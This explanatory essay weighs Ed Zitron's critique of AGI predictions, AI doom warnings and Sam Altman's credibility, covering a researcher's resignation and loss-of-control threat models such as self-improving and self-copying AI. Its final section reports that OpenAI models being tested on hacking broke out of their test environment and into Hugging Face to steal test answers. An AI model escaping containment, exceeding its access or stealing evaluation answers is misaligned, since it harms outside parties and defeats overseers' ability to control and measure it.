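# Ed Zitron on AGI claims, AI doom and Sam Altman

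## Who Ed Zitron is and what he argues against

Ed Zitron is a British writer, podcaster and public relations executive who has become one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. He writes mostly about generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, and about large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on LLMs. Zitron grants that such products can do some useful things, but he argues that they earn far less than they cost. He thinks the companies hold investors' attention by talking about machines that nobody knows how to build.

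AI executives predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks, and often say it will arrive soon. Some of the same executives warn that advanced AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. Zitron argues that both the promise and the warning serve to bring in attention and money, and he names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as the leading salesman. In the spring of 2025, he said on Guy Kawasaki's podcast Remarkable People that people "vaguely say AGI is coming" so that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, can raise more money, or so that Altman can get a third Koenigsegg, a very expensive Swedish sports car.

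### Newsletter, podcast and agency

Zitron began his career in public relations in 2008 and has run his own agency, EZPR, since 2012 or 2013 (he was not sure which when he talked to Kawasaki). A couple of people work with him, mainly on media relations, which means persuading journalists to cover a client. On the home page of his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, he still introduces himself as "a PR person and writer".

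Zitron says his newsletter had 300 subscribers when he began it in 2020 and 60,000 by the spring of 2025. Rose (2026) put the figure above 80,000 in January 2026 in a Guardian profile, *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*. Over the six weeks to 1 September 2026, Zitron published about two essays a week, with estimated reading times of 25 to 50 minutes. Nearly half were only for subscribers who pay $70 a year.

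Zitron started his podcast, Better Offline, in early 2024. In an interview carried by The Nation (2024) that March, the host, Paris Marx, mentioned that Zitron had just started it. An older author's note in Scientific American lists a previous show, 15 Minutes in Hell. Esquire, Vulture and The Information named Better Offline among the best podcasts of 2024, according to Multitude's *Ed Zitron is Pissed Off About Big Tech*, which also announced a book, *Why Everything Stopped Working*, for late 2026.

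In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, Heer (2026) complains that the press keeps presenting Zitron as its AI skeptic when it could turn to more sober and better qualified people. Heer relies on the programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed Zitron's forecasts and found that many were wrong.

### What people mean by AGI and by doom

AGI has no agreed definition, which matters for judging Zitron's arguments. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other companies and researchers set the bar higher or lower, but they mostly define AGI by what a system can do and don't require it to feel anything or be aware of itself.

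In his June 2024 essay *The Rot-Com Bubble*, Zitron instead describes AGI as a machine that "experiences human-like cognition". On Remarkable People he called it "the conscious computer", said he loved the idea, and complained that nobody wanted to discuss the rights such a machine might deserve. So when he says today's methods cannot produce AGI, he is partly ruling out something the companies have not promised. An AI that did an accountant's whole job with no inner life would be progress toward AGI as OpenAI defines it, but not as Zitron does.

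"Doom" is an informal word for existential risk, which here means the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. Safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under control, usually picture developers building a system more capable than themselves. The system pursues an aim they did not intend, and by the time they notice, they can no longer correct it or switch it off. The system need not be conscious or malicious for this to happen. Many researchers also worry that people might use AI to design a pathogen.

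Much of the concern developed in two overlapping movements, effective altruism and rationalism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time; some try to earn as much as possible to give it away, as the Columbia Journalism Review explains. Rationalists, a mostly online community devoted to reasoning better, were arguing about runaway AI years before ChatGPT.

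The companies took up the same language. In May 2023 Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the "risk of extinction" from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Companies also publish much narrower claims about the dangers of particular models, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. Evidence for these claims may have little bearing on the risk of extinction.

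### November 2023

Zitron dates his sustained interest in AI to a five-day leadership crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit whose mission was to build AGI that "benefits humanity" controlled the OpenAI business that sold ChatGPT, in which Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion. On Friday 17 November the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been fully candid with its members but explaining little else. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. By Tuesday night Altman was set to return and most of the board was out.

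Why the board acted remained unclear for some time. One theory, which the Columbia Journalism Review drew from press reports, was that it acted because of a quarrel among the directors involving Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher prominent in effective altruism. For people who feared existential risk, the outcome was bad whatever the cause. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* describes the old board, which was largely independent of the business and obliged to serve humanity, as critical to what made OpenAI unusual. That board lasted less than a week in an open fight with Altman, who had spent part of that same year touring the world and warning governments about AI's dangers.

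Zitron responded at the time with an opinion piece in Scientific American, *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, which may surprise readers who know only his later work. He calls the nonprofit's mission "a noble goal" and the departing directors "technological idealists". He mentions the fear of extinction but doesn't make his later argument that doom talk is marketing, although Altman's warnings were already famous. He is angry that rich men used their power to overturn a nonprofit's personnel decision they disliked, and he concludes that OpenAI would from then on answer to Microsoft and venture capital.

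Two years later, he told the story differently in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He recalled that the reaction to the firing "was like a cult" and could not remember anyone behaving that way over the iPhone or cloud computing. So he looked at the products, which generated text and images, not very well in his opinion. Then he looked into the finances. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were all promoting AI, but none of them would say how much they made or lost on it. He said he was "jokerified" when The Information, a technology news site, reported in mid-2024 that OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year.

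The two accounts are largely compatible. The 2023 article already noted that OpenAI was on course for more than $1 billion in revenue without being clearly profitable, and that most of Microsoft's investment was credits for its own cloud computers. But Zitron's emphasis moved from who controls OpenAI to whether it makes sense as a business, and he went on to write essays attacking Altman by name.

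### Why the industry would need a story

A company's valuation is the price investors put on the whole company. For a private company, it is usually based on what the latest investors paid for their shares. At the time of the firing, OpenAI's rumored valuation was $80 billion, nearly eighty times its annual revenue of a little over $1 billion. Investors pay that much for what they expect a business to become, rather than for what it is now, and Zitron's economic idea starts from that expectation.

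He calls the idea the Rot Economy, and *The Rot-Com Bubble* explains it at length. For about fifteen years, technology companies could count on new mass markets such as search, smartphones, social media and cloud computing. Investors came to require fast growth and priced shares accordingly. Then room to grow ran short. Only 100 million people came online between 2022 and 2023, the smallest rise in eighteen years, and from 2021 to 2024 visits to Google's site fell by 5.3 percent, to Amazon's by 11.6 percent and to Facebook's by 27.7 percent. The industry looked for new markets, but cryptocurrency did not replace money, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spent $36 billion on a virtual world that few people wanted to visit. Generative AI had what Zitron calls "the hint of utility, the scent of a product", which was enough for companies to present it to the markets as the next cloud computing. He argues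 that because today's product cannot justify the price, executives talk about future products, the biggest of which is AGI.

Zitron's traffic figures are weak evidence because they count visits through a web browser and leave out apps. He mentions this gap but dismisses it, though a person who moves from Facebook's website to its app is still using Facebook. Falling visits also don't mean falling revenue. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, both reported much higher annual revenue for 2024 than for 2021, while visits to their sites fell. Zitron has better evidence for his claim about investors. As he told Bateman, investors were disappointed when the chipmaker Nvidia reported growth of 55 percent in 2025, because it used to grow by more than 100 percent. That reaction gives executives a strong reason to promise another boom. But they would have the same reason if the boom were real, so the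 growth thesis explains why executives might exaggerate without showing whether they did.

Zitron argues that AI is a bubble. He thinks spending on it has run far ahead of what customers will pay, and that the gap will close when investment collapses. In November 2025 he compared more than half a trillion dollars of investment with perhaps $60 or $70 billion of revenue. In Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he added that the demand is misleading because companies sell subscriptions for far less than the cost of the computing that subscribers use. The host, Eric Newcomer, objected that customers who complain about rising prices plainly want the product. Zitron agreed that they see value in it, but said they had judged that value at an unsustainably low price.

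Zitron does not expect the technology to disappear. In *No More Worlds Left to Conquer*, a version of the 2024 essay for the news site Sherwood, he expects the large technology companies to absorb the AI firms and reuse their computers. He thinks small investors would suffer most. When Bateman asked what would change his mind, Zitron said somebody would have to find a way to run LLMs for a tiny fraction of a cent per query.

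Whether Zitron is right about the finances doesn't settle whether Altman believes what he says about AGI or exaggerates it. Many internet investors lost their money when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, but the internet still went on to change most of what its promoters had said it would. Zitron's financial case is therefore relevant to claims about AGI and doom mainly because it shows how much money depends on people believing them.

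### The conflict-of-interest charge

In October 2025 WIRED ran a profile headlined "Ed Zitron Gets Paid to Love AI. He Also Gets Paid to Hate AI". It charged that Zitron tells the public AI is a con while doing public relations for AI companies. In a passage that Longreads reproduces, the profile calls this an "obvious contradiction" that Zitron does not hide but rarely discusses, and says he earns part of his living "trying to gin up attention for AI companies".

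Kawasaki had raised much the same question on Remarkable People some months earlier, asking how Zitron could condemn the Rot Economy and also pitch stories for technology firms. Zitron said he keeps the two jobs separate and doesn't cover clients in his newsletter or on his podcast. He picks clients he respects, takes no cryptocurrency companies, and would turn down Meta, Google and Microsoft, though he would probably work for Apple. When he hosted a live radio show at CES, the electronics fair, he invited journalists on before he pitched them anything, so that neither the invitation nor the pitch could look like a condition of the other.

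That addresses the simple version of the worry, that a client could buy praise. But the two jobs are not completely separate, because his fame as a critic helps the agency. Zitron more or less said so in the same answer, explaining that clients like his writing because journalists know who he is and trust him not to bring them rubbish.

Zitron's client list is a fair reason for caution where readers have to take his word. In 2025 he published figures for OpenAI's computing costs from documents he had viewed, and anyone relying on those figures has to trust that he read and selected them fairly. But most of what he writes about AGI and doom starts from executives' public statements, so anyone can look up the statements and check his reasoning, regardless of who his clients are.

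AI clients would gain from enthusiasm about AI, so their fees are a poor explanation for Zitron's hostility to it. His subscriptions are a better explanation. Subscribers pay $70 a year to read an opponent of the industry, and he would presumably lose many of them if he decided that OpenAI was a sound business. Newcomer pressed him on a similar point, asking whether pure skepticism can become its own kind of shtick.

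Zitron can hardly object to questions about his income, since he raises the same question about others. He argues that Altman and Amodei profit when people believe AGI is near, and he wants readers to discount the belief for that reason. If his income does not settle whether he is right about AI, the same is true of Altman and Amodei, so he has to show that particular statements were false or that the people who made them knew better.

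## Sam Altman's statements and the claim that AGI is near

Zitron's case against AGI predictions is spread over several newsletters that he wrote between May 2024 and August 2025. It comes down to four claims:

1. Altman is an unreliable witness who gains when people believe him.
2. AGI has no fixed meaning, so nobody can catch him out.
3. He and the industry's other promoters talk about what AI will do and seldom about what it does.
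4. This talk brings in money that the products could not raise on their own.

Zitron concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive are marketing. He usually means that Altman doesn't believe them, not just that they help sell AI. In *Put Up Or Shut Up* (July 2024), he writes that Altman is "more than aware" that OpenAI will likely never build AGI. By his second appearance on the Newcomer Podcast, he was arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic are running a deliberate con.

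### Altman as a witness

Zitron wrote *Sam Altman Is Full Of Shit* in May 2024, during a dispute over whether OpenAI had copied Scarlett Johansson's voice. OpenAI had just launched a talking assistant, and Altman had posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson voices an AI. Johansson then said that OpenAI had asked twice to use her voice and that she had declined. OpenAI withdrew the assistant's voice but said it belonged to another actress, cast before the company contacted Johansson. Zitron thought it most plausible that OpenAI "simply pirated her likeness", and he told readers to stop listening to anything Altman says.

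Within days The Washington Post reported, from documents and interviews, that OpenAI had indeed hired the other actress months before Altman approached Johansson, and had not asked the actress to imitate anyone. That weakens the charge of piracy. Still, Altman's post had encouraged the comparison that OpenAI then denied.

Zitron's *Silicon Valley's False Prophet* (June 2024) reviews Altman's career. It describes a man who rose by impressing powerful people, since his first company, Loopt, never caught on. The essay is most useful on Altman's financial interests. Altman declined to take shares in OpenAI, as New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) reported, but he could still profit from its growth through his other investments. Zitron cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Altman held stakes in more than 400 other companies, worth nearly $3 billion, and that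 some of them did business with OpenAI. These included Reddit and Helion, a nuclear fusion startup that Altman chaired and had put $375 million into. OpenAI was negotiating to buy electricity from Helion.

A year later Zitron criticized how Altman talks in a newsletter that opens with the question *Have you ever heard Sam Altman speak?* He quotes an interview in which Altman says that AI will discover new science within five to ten years. Altman's evidence is that he has heard of biologists who got a good idea from a model. Zitron, who says he has media trained hundreds of people, thinks Altman sounds like "a huge idiot" and gets away with it because interviewers never ask what he means. Zitron is right that this evidence is hearsay. But in the same exchange Altman volunteered that nobody could yet ask ChatGPT to figure out new physics and expect it to work, which suggests that he wasn't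 only trying to inflate the product.

Other people have documented Altman's dishonesty better than Zitron has. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired him, said in May 2024, by Zitron's summary, that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and that its members learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Toner had lost that fight and was hardly neutral. In March 2024, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the firing had concluded that the board and Altman had lost trust in each other, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

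In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Sam Altman in The New Yorker. Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people and read previously undisclosed internal memos, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Some of the memos came from Dario Amodei and from Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist when Altman was fired. Farrow and Marantz call the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

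All this is a good reason to give Altman's word little weight, but not to believe the opposite of what he says. It makes more sense to check his claims against other evidence. Despite their accusations against Altman, Sutskever and Amodei still thought the technology could be transformative, and both left OpenAI and founded companies to build very powerful AI themselves. They have money at stake too, so their belief is not independent proof, but their testimony can hardly show that Altman made up the prospect of AGI.

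Zitron also misreports Altman at one point. In *Silicon Valley's False Prophet* he mocks Altman for having seen "absolutely no reason to believe" that computers would be able to copy his brain by 2029, and he credits the remark to New York Magazine. Altman actually told Tad Friend, in an October 2016 profile for The New Yorker, that there was no reason to believe that in about thirteen years we *won't* have hardware capable of replicating his brain. Zitron dropped the "won't", which reversed the prediction. Readers of his version would think that Altman used to doubt what he now sells, but Altman was already predicting it in 2016, at least for the hardware.

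### How Altman has used the word

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work. By 2023 Altman was setting a lower standard. New York Magazine quotes him likening AGI to "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". An AI could be as good as an ordinary colleague and still fall well short of the charter's definition.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used a third definition. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed the year before to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The threshold mattered because Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI reached AGI. This is a strange test of intelligence, since a product might make that much money without being very intelligent. It fits Zitron's view that the talk of AGI is really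 about money. But it is also the least vague of the three definitions, and it gave the two companies a reason not to use the word loosely with each other. In October 2025 they changed the terms so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

In public, Altman has been much freer:

- In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Fortune (2024) worked out that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days almost fourteen.
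- That autumn he told Reddit users that AGI was "achievable with current hardware", a claim that Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is “Achievable With Current Hardware”*, called bold but largely meaningless.
- In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it".
- In August 2025 he said AGI was "not a super useful term", and that what mattered was the continuing exponential growth in what models can do.
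- In June 2026 he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reported.

Zitron compares Altman's January and August 2025 statements and calls the whole thing "total bullshit". He misdates the first to June, which makes the change look quicker than it was, but seven months is still quick. In January Altman relied on a traditional understanding of AGI, which he dismissed in August as not very useful. It was a convenient time to drop the term, because a company that says it knows how to build AGI will soon have to demonstrate it.

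Altman's dates have moved much less than his definitions. In 2016 he expected the necessary hardware by about 2029. The early end of his "few thousand days" falls in 2030, and in 2026 he was still saying 2030. These predictions concern different things, so they aren't one consistent forecast. But someone who was simply keeping investors waiting with false promises would probably keep pushing the date back.

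Zitron is right that "AGI" is a vague term, but it still means something. "Tall" has no exact threshold either, but we can still say that some people are clearly tall and others aren't. Most people who use the term AGI would apply it to a system that did nearly every office job better than people do, but not to the ChatGPT of 2022. So a prediction of AGI by 2030 could turn out clearly right, clearly wrong or arguable. The vagueness does harm when a speaker means a system as capable as an ordinary colleague and lets investors imagine a superhuman one. Asking which definition the speaker has in mind would stop that.

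In an interview that Zitron quotes, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to announce that they had reached AGI, and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent. Zitron complains that Nadella isn't saying anything, but the remark is quite useful to Zitron, because the head of OpenAI's most important backer was refusing to take such announcements seriously and naming a number to check instead.

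Zitron's own use of the word causes a similar problem. *Put Up Or Shut Up* attacks OpenAI's five-level scale for tracking its progress, which runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization. OpenAI put itself at the first level, which Zitron compares to saying you're on the first step to becoming Spider-Man because you're a man. He is right that OpenAI had not explained how it would measure the steps. But he then says that the third level, systems that can take actions, would need "a level of sentience", which again adds consciousness to what OpenAI promised. A system can take actions without being sentient, as a thermostat does.

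### What AI "will" do

In August 2025 Zitron published a 16,000-word guide, *How To Argue With An AI Booster*, in Where's Your Ed At. He uses "booster" for someone who promotes generative AI more out of allegiance than evidence. He advises readers to stop a booster who says "AI will" and ask what AI can do now. If the booster insists on talking about the future, he suggests getting them to agree to a date and holding them to it.

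This is good advice, but Zitron doesn't follow it himself. In his entry on AGI he argues that nobody knows how human thinking works, so nobody can reproduce it in a machine, and that LLMs cannot and "will never" learn and re-evaluate things as people do. He adds that "we don't know if AGI is possible, anyone claiming they do is lying". But "never" is also a claim about the future, and it sets no date on which anyone could hold him to it. If nobody knows whether AGI is possible, Zitron doesn't know that it isn't. And people who wrongly claim to know may be overconfident rather than lying.

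Zitron had already wrongly doubted one product that OpenAI said it was working on. In July 2024 Reuters reported on Strawberry, an OpenAI project to make models that could reason through problems. In *Put Up Or Shut Up*, Zitron compared it to the promises of the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a cryptocurrency venture that had advertised a clubhouse in Miami, and thought the venture was more likely to deliver. OpenAI released the model that September under the name o1. By the time of the booster guide, Zitron was treating reasoning models as standard products and complaining about how much computing they used. He still put "reasoning" in quotation marks, and whether the word fits is open to debate.

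The guide also has an entry on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its research until they far surpass people. Zitron calls it "fan fiction" and refuses to go through it line by line. He says that nobody has built the self-teaching agents at its center or shown that it can be done, and that "nobody will do it". He also quotes another critic, Sarah Lyons, who thinks the scenario is a marketing device to scare people into buying a product.

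Kokotajlo's group is a nonprofit and has no AI model to sell. It also put dates on its claims and later checked them, as Zitron asks boosters to do. Early in 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The scenario was therefore too fast but broadly right about the direction, which is hard to reconcile with calling it fan fiction. The grades don't settle Zitron's main objection, though, because the part he finds absurd, in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, comes mostly in 2027.

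### Had ChatGPT stopped growing?

Zitron has also made checkable claims, such as his claim in *Silicon Valley's False Prophet* that OpenAI's growth was stalling. He cited a report by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that OpenAI was claiming 100 million ChatGPT users in the spring of 2024, the same number it had claimed in November 2023. Stalling growth mattered to Zitron's argument because he expected a desperate Altman to fall back on hype.

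That August OpenAI said it had 200 million weekly users. Zitron put the number in his newsletters at 500 million in mid-2025 and 700 million a week in August 2025. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, gives 900 million a week by July 2026. ChatGPT's audience grew about ninefold in the two years after Zitron reported that it had stalled.

He had relied on two identical round numbers from OpenAI's announcements, and the company was most likely repeating an old figure. In the guide he objects that OpenAI has never defined an active user, who might be someone who opens ChatGPT once a week. In the mid-2025 newsletter he adds that very few users pay. Those are fair points about how much the users are worth, but they don't support his earlier claim that growth had stopped, because the 100 million figure he used to argue it was just as undefined.

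### From AGI claims to money

The clearest link between talk of AGI and money comes from Altman himself. In a February 2025 blog post, he used a forecast about AI, whether or not he believed it, to argue for more spending. He wrote that as AI becomes steadily more intelligent, its value to society rises far faster, so he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop" soon. PC Gamer pointed out that he had good reason to stress this at the time, because the Chinese startup DeepSeek had recently shaken investors' confidence with a model supposedly trained for a fraction of the usual cost.

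Investors have also funded companies on prospects alone. The guide notes that Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, each left and raised enormous sums for companies that had no product. Zitron calls this a grift. But their investors could see that there was no product. They were betting on two people who had helped build ChatGPT, and a venture investor may think such a bet worthwhile even if it will probably fail. So these deals support Zitron's claim that expectations bring in money, but they don't show that anyone was deceived.

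The timing of Altman's statements is suggestive at best. He published his "few thousand days" post nine days before OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another longtime critic, says in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that when Altman is in trouble he often tries to change the story with hype. But OpenAI is nearly always raising money or in trouble, so almost anything Altman says will fall close to one or the other.

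Altman's statements in August 2025 don't fit the theory well. While OpenAI was reportedly discussing a sale of employees' shares that would value it at $500 billion, he played down the term AGI and told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Zitron could reply that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5, had just disappointed many users and that Altman was lowering expectations. But if hyping AI and playing it down both count as marketing, the theory can explain anything Altman says.

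It is also hard to know how much OpenAI could have raised without talking about AGI, because investors had a fast-growing product to look at as well. Willison (2025) describes a low-key launch that brought ChatGPT a million users in five days, and quotes OpenAI staff who had not expected it to become so popular. Zitron thinks excited press coverage drove much of its growth after that.

The weakest part of Zitron's case is the claim that Altman knows his statements about AGI are false. Altman's belief looks sincere, and rather extreme. He was blogging about machines smarter than people in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, when he had no AI company to raise money for. He thought it very possible that human intelligence just emerges from a few algorithms with a lot of computing power, according to the text reposted in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 &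 2*. Torres notes that Altman has also signed up with a startup called Nectome to have his brain "uploaded" to a computer when he dies.

Even if Altman sincerely believes his predicted dates for AGI, that does not make them reliable, and he can still choose how to define AGI and when to make his claims to suit his audience. Zitron's case would be much stronger if he could show that Altman gave investors one date and colleagues a later one, but his essays on Altman contain no such evidence.

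## AI doom and the safety claims of AI companies

An executive who predicts AGI is praising his own product. It is less obvious why he would add that the product might wipe out humanity. Zitron explains it in three ways, which need different evidence:

- **The sales claim:** doom talk makes AI seem powerful and so brings in money. In May 2024 Zitron wrote that Altman "needs you to believe that AI will kill us all", because otherwise people would notice that he is "a lobbyist and a liar".
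- **The cult claim:** doom talk is the sincere creed of a "cult" of effective altruists and rationalists, as he put it on Better Offline in September 2026.
- **The diversion claim:** doom talk draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

In June 2024 Zitron granted that there are "genuine safety issues with artificial intelligence to consider", but he thought AI insiders were wrong to fear "the computer coming alive" when they could be fearing Altman.

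### Salesmen and believers

The claim that fear of AI helps sell it is older than Zitron's version. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology panics, made it in 2023 in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*: "The paranoia is the marketing." She compared this paranoia to the alarm over Facebook's influence on elections, which made Facebook look to advertisers as if it could persuade anyone of anything. She also quoted the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that OpenAI needn't worry about scaring off customers when it was selling "fearsome power".

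The best evidence for the cult claim is how some believers behave among themselves. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people listened to a choir while the chandeliers dimmed one by one. At the darkest point the organizer told them, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it". Duncan is very critical of this subculture, but the ceremony suggests that its members' fear is sincere, since nobody would stage such an evening for investors.

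Both claims can be true if they are about different people. In the economist Bruce Yandle's classic example, Baptists campaign for a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support the ban because it is good for business. Similarly, frightened researchers could be sincere while companies repeat their warnings because they make the product seem impressive. But Zitron also says that OpenAI and Anthropic are running a deliberate con. People can't con anyone about a danger they believe in, though they can exaggerate it, which is a lesser charge.

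Some insiders say that company leaders also believe in the danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives tone down their language in the press but "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His former colleague Samuel Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). If fear were mainly a sales pitch, we would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon and Marks belong to the circle Zitron distrusts, so their word isn't decisive. Coxon also found the true views of OpenAI's executives harder to make out.

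Zitron has relied on safety researchers himself when they criticized Altman. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-head of OpenAI's team on long-term risks, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Zitron used this against Altman and praised Leike as one of the "actual computer scientists". A few weeks later, insiders at several AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public, and Zitron called it a monument to Altman's "marketing machine". Altman's marketing is an odd explanation for the letter, because the insiders were asking companies to stop silencing their critics. They objected to the kind of agreement Zitron himself had complained about in May, when he criticized OpenAI for making departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares for speaking out.

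### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

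Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He called the risk from current models "low", according to CTV News.

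Coxon told TIME that he left because "it's obvious that things are speeding up" and they are "not under control". The Bhutanese reprinted the interview as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. Coxon pointed to mathematics, where OpenAI had announced that about 10,000 AI agents working at once had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He feared that if AI became as good at AI research, each generation of models would speed up work on the next. In a Wall Street Journal interview republished by To Vima, he said things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He had found Anthropic's safety work earnest, but he thought no company could build such systems responsibly unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

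Zitron (2026) responded six days after the resignation in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*. He calls Coxon's warnings "specious" and says Coxon was mostly repeating what colleagues had told him. He quotes Forlini's complaint that Coxon offered no emails, no examples of leaders ignoring a warning and no proposals. Zitron leaves out that Forlini also credited Coxon for giving up his shares and did not agree with critics who said Coxon had done more harm than good.

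The complaint about evidence is fair. Coxon exposed no misconduct, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. But his main claim was that nobody knows how to control the systems these companies are trying to build. A leaked email would add little, because the person in charge of the work at Anthropic has said much the same in public. Coxon's post made no proposal, but he told TIME that the leading companies should at least agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of powerful models to build their successors.

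Zitron is wrong to say that Coxon leaves nobody responsible, since Coxon blames two companies by name in the post. Zitron also mocks Coxon for telling CBS that an AI could make ten thousand copies of itself, arguing that a large model takes up terabytes. That size would make copying slow and easier to notice, but not impossible. A runaway model would probably have more trouble finding enough specialized chips to run the copies.

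Zitron, who owns a PR agency, hints that a nonprofit or a PR firm helped Coxon, but he doesn't name one. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, goes further and argues that Coxon had belonged to an organized movement of AI doomers before he joined either company, and that the movement orchestrated the publicity. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI, so he isn't neutral either, but even he thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Coxon could be sincere and still have had help with publicity. If Goertzel is right, the episode supports the cult claim and weakens the sales claim.

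Coxon also seems to have had little financial reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and told Mills that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned OpenAI shares, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives seems unlikely to raise their price.

Zitron could point to the timing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $2 trillion. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company stressed responsible development when courting investors. This suggests a better version of the sales claim, in which Anthropic profits from looking like the careful company in a dangerous industry. In June 2026, around the time it filed for the share sale, Anthropic urged companies to consider slowing or pausing their most advanced work, according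 to 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*. But Coxon's resignation hurt its careful image, because he had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety and left saying that it wasn't acting responsibly.

Zitron partly concedes that the fear had stopped being useful. He compares Coxon's post to a viral essay from February 2026 about AI's progress, "except this time the narrative got a little out of hand" and frightened a lot of people. Merchant's view has changed more. In 2023 he explained how doom talk helped OpenAI. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, still doesn't believe AI will exterminate humanity, but he thinks the idea may now strengthen the movement against big technology companies.

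### Software with plans

Zitron says the one tangible thing Coxon discussed was the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to Jacen (2026), it disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers, and five days later OpenAI said that its own models had done it. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. They got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks few people were ready to face what the attack implied.

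According to Jacen, OpenAI said its models had broken out of a "highly isolated environment". Other writers put more weight on human error. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* blames OpenAI's poor protections and a vulnerable database at Hugging Face, drawing on a TechCrunch report about OpenAI's "human mistake". Zitron relies on the computer scientist Cal Newport, a frequent guest on Better Offline, who starts by explaining that OpenAI had asked the models to work through a set of hacking exercises, which makes it less surprising that they hacked something.

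Zitron objects to describing this as AI having "plans" or acting on its own. He calls the models "poorly-programmed cloud software" that some of the world's largest companies run on their own infrastructure. He is right that word choice can shift blame. "An AI escaped" sounds like a natural accident, while "OpenAI's software broke into another company during a test" makes it clear who is responsible.

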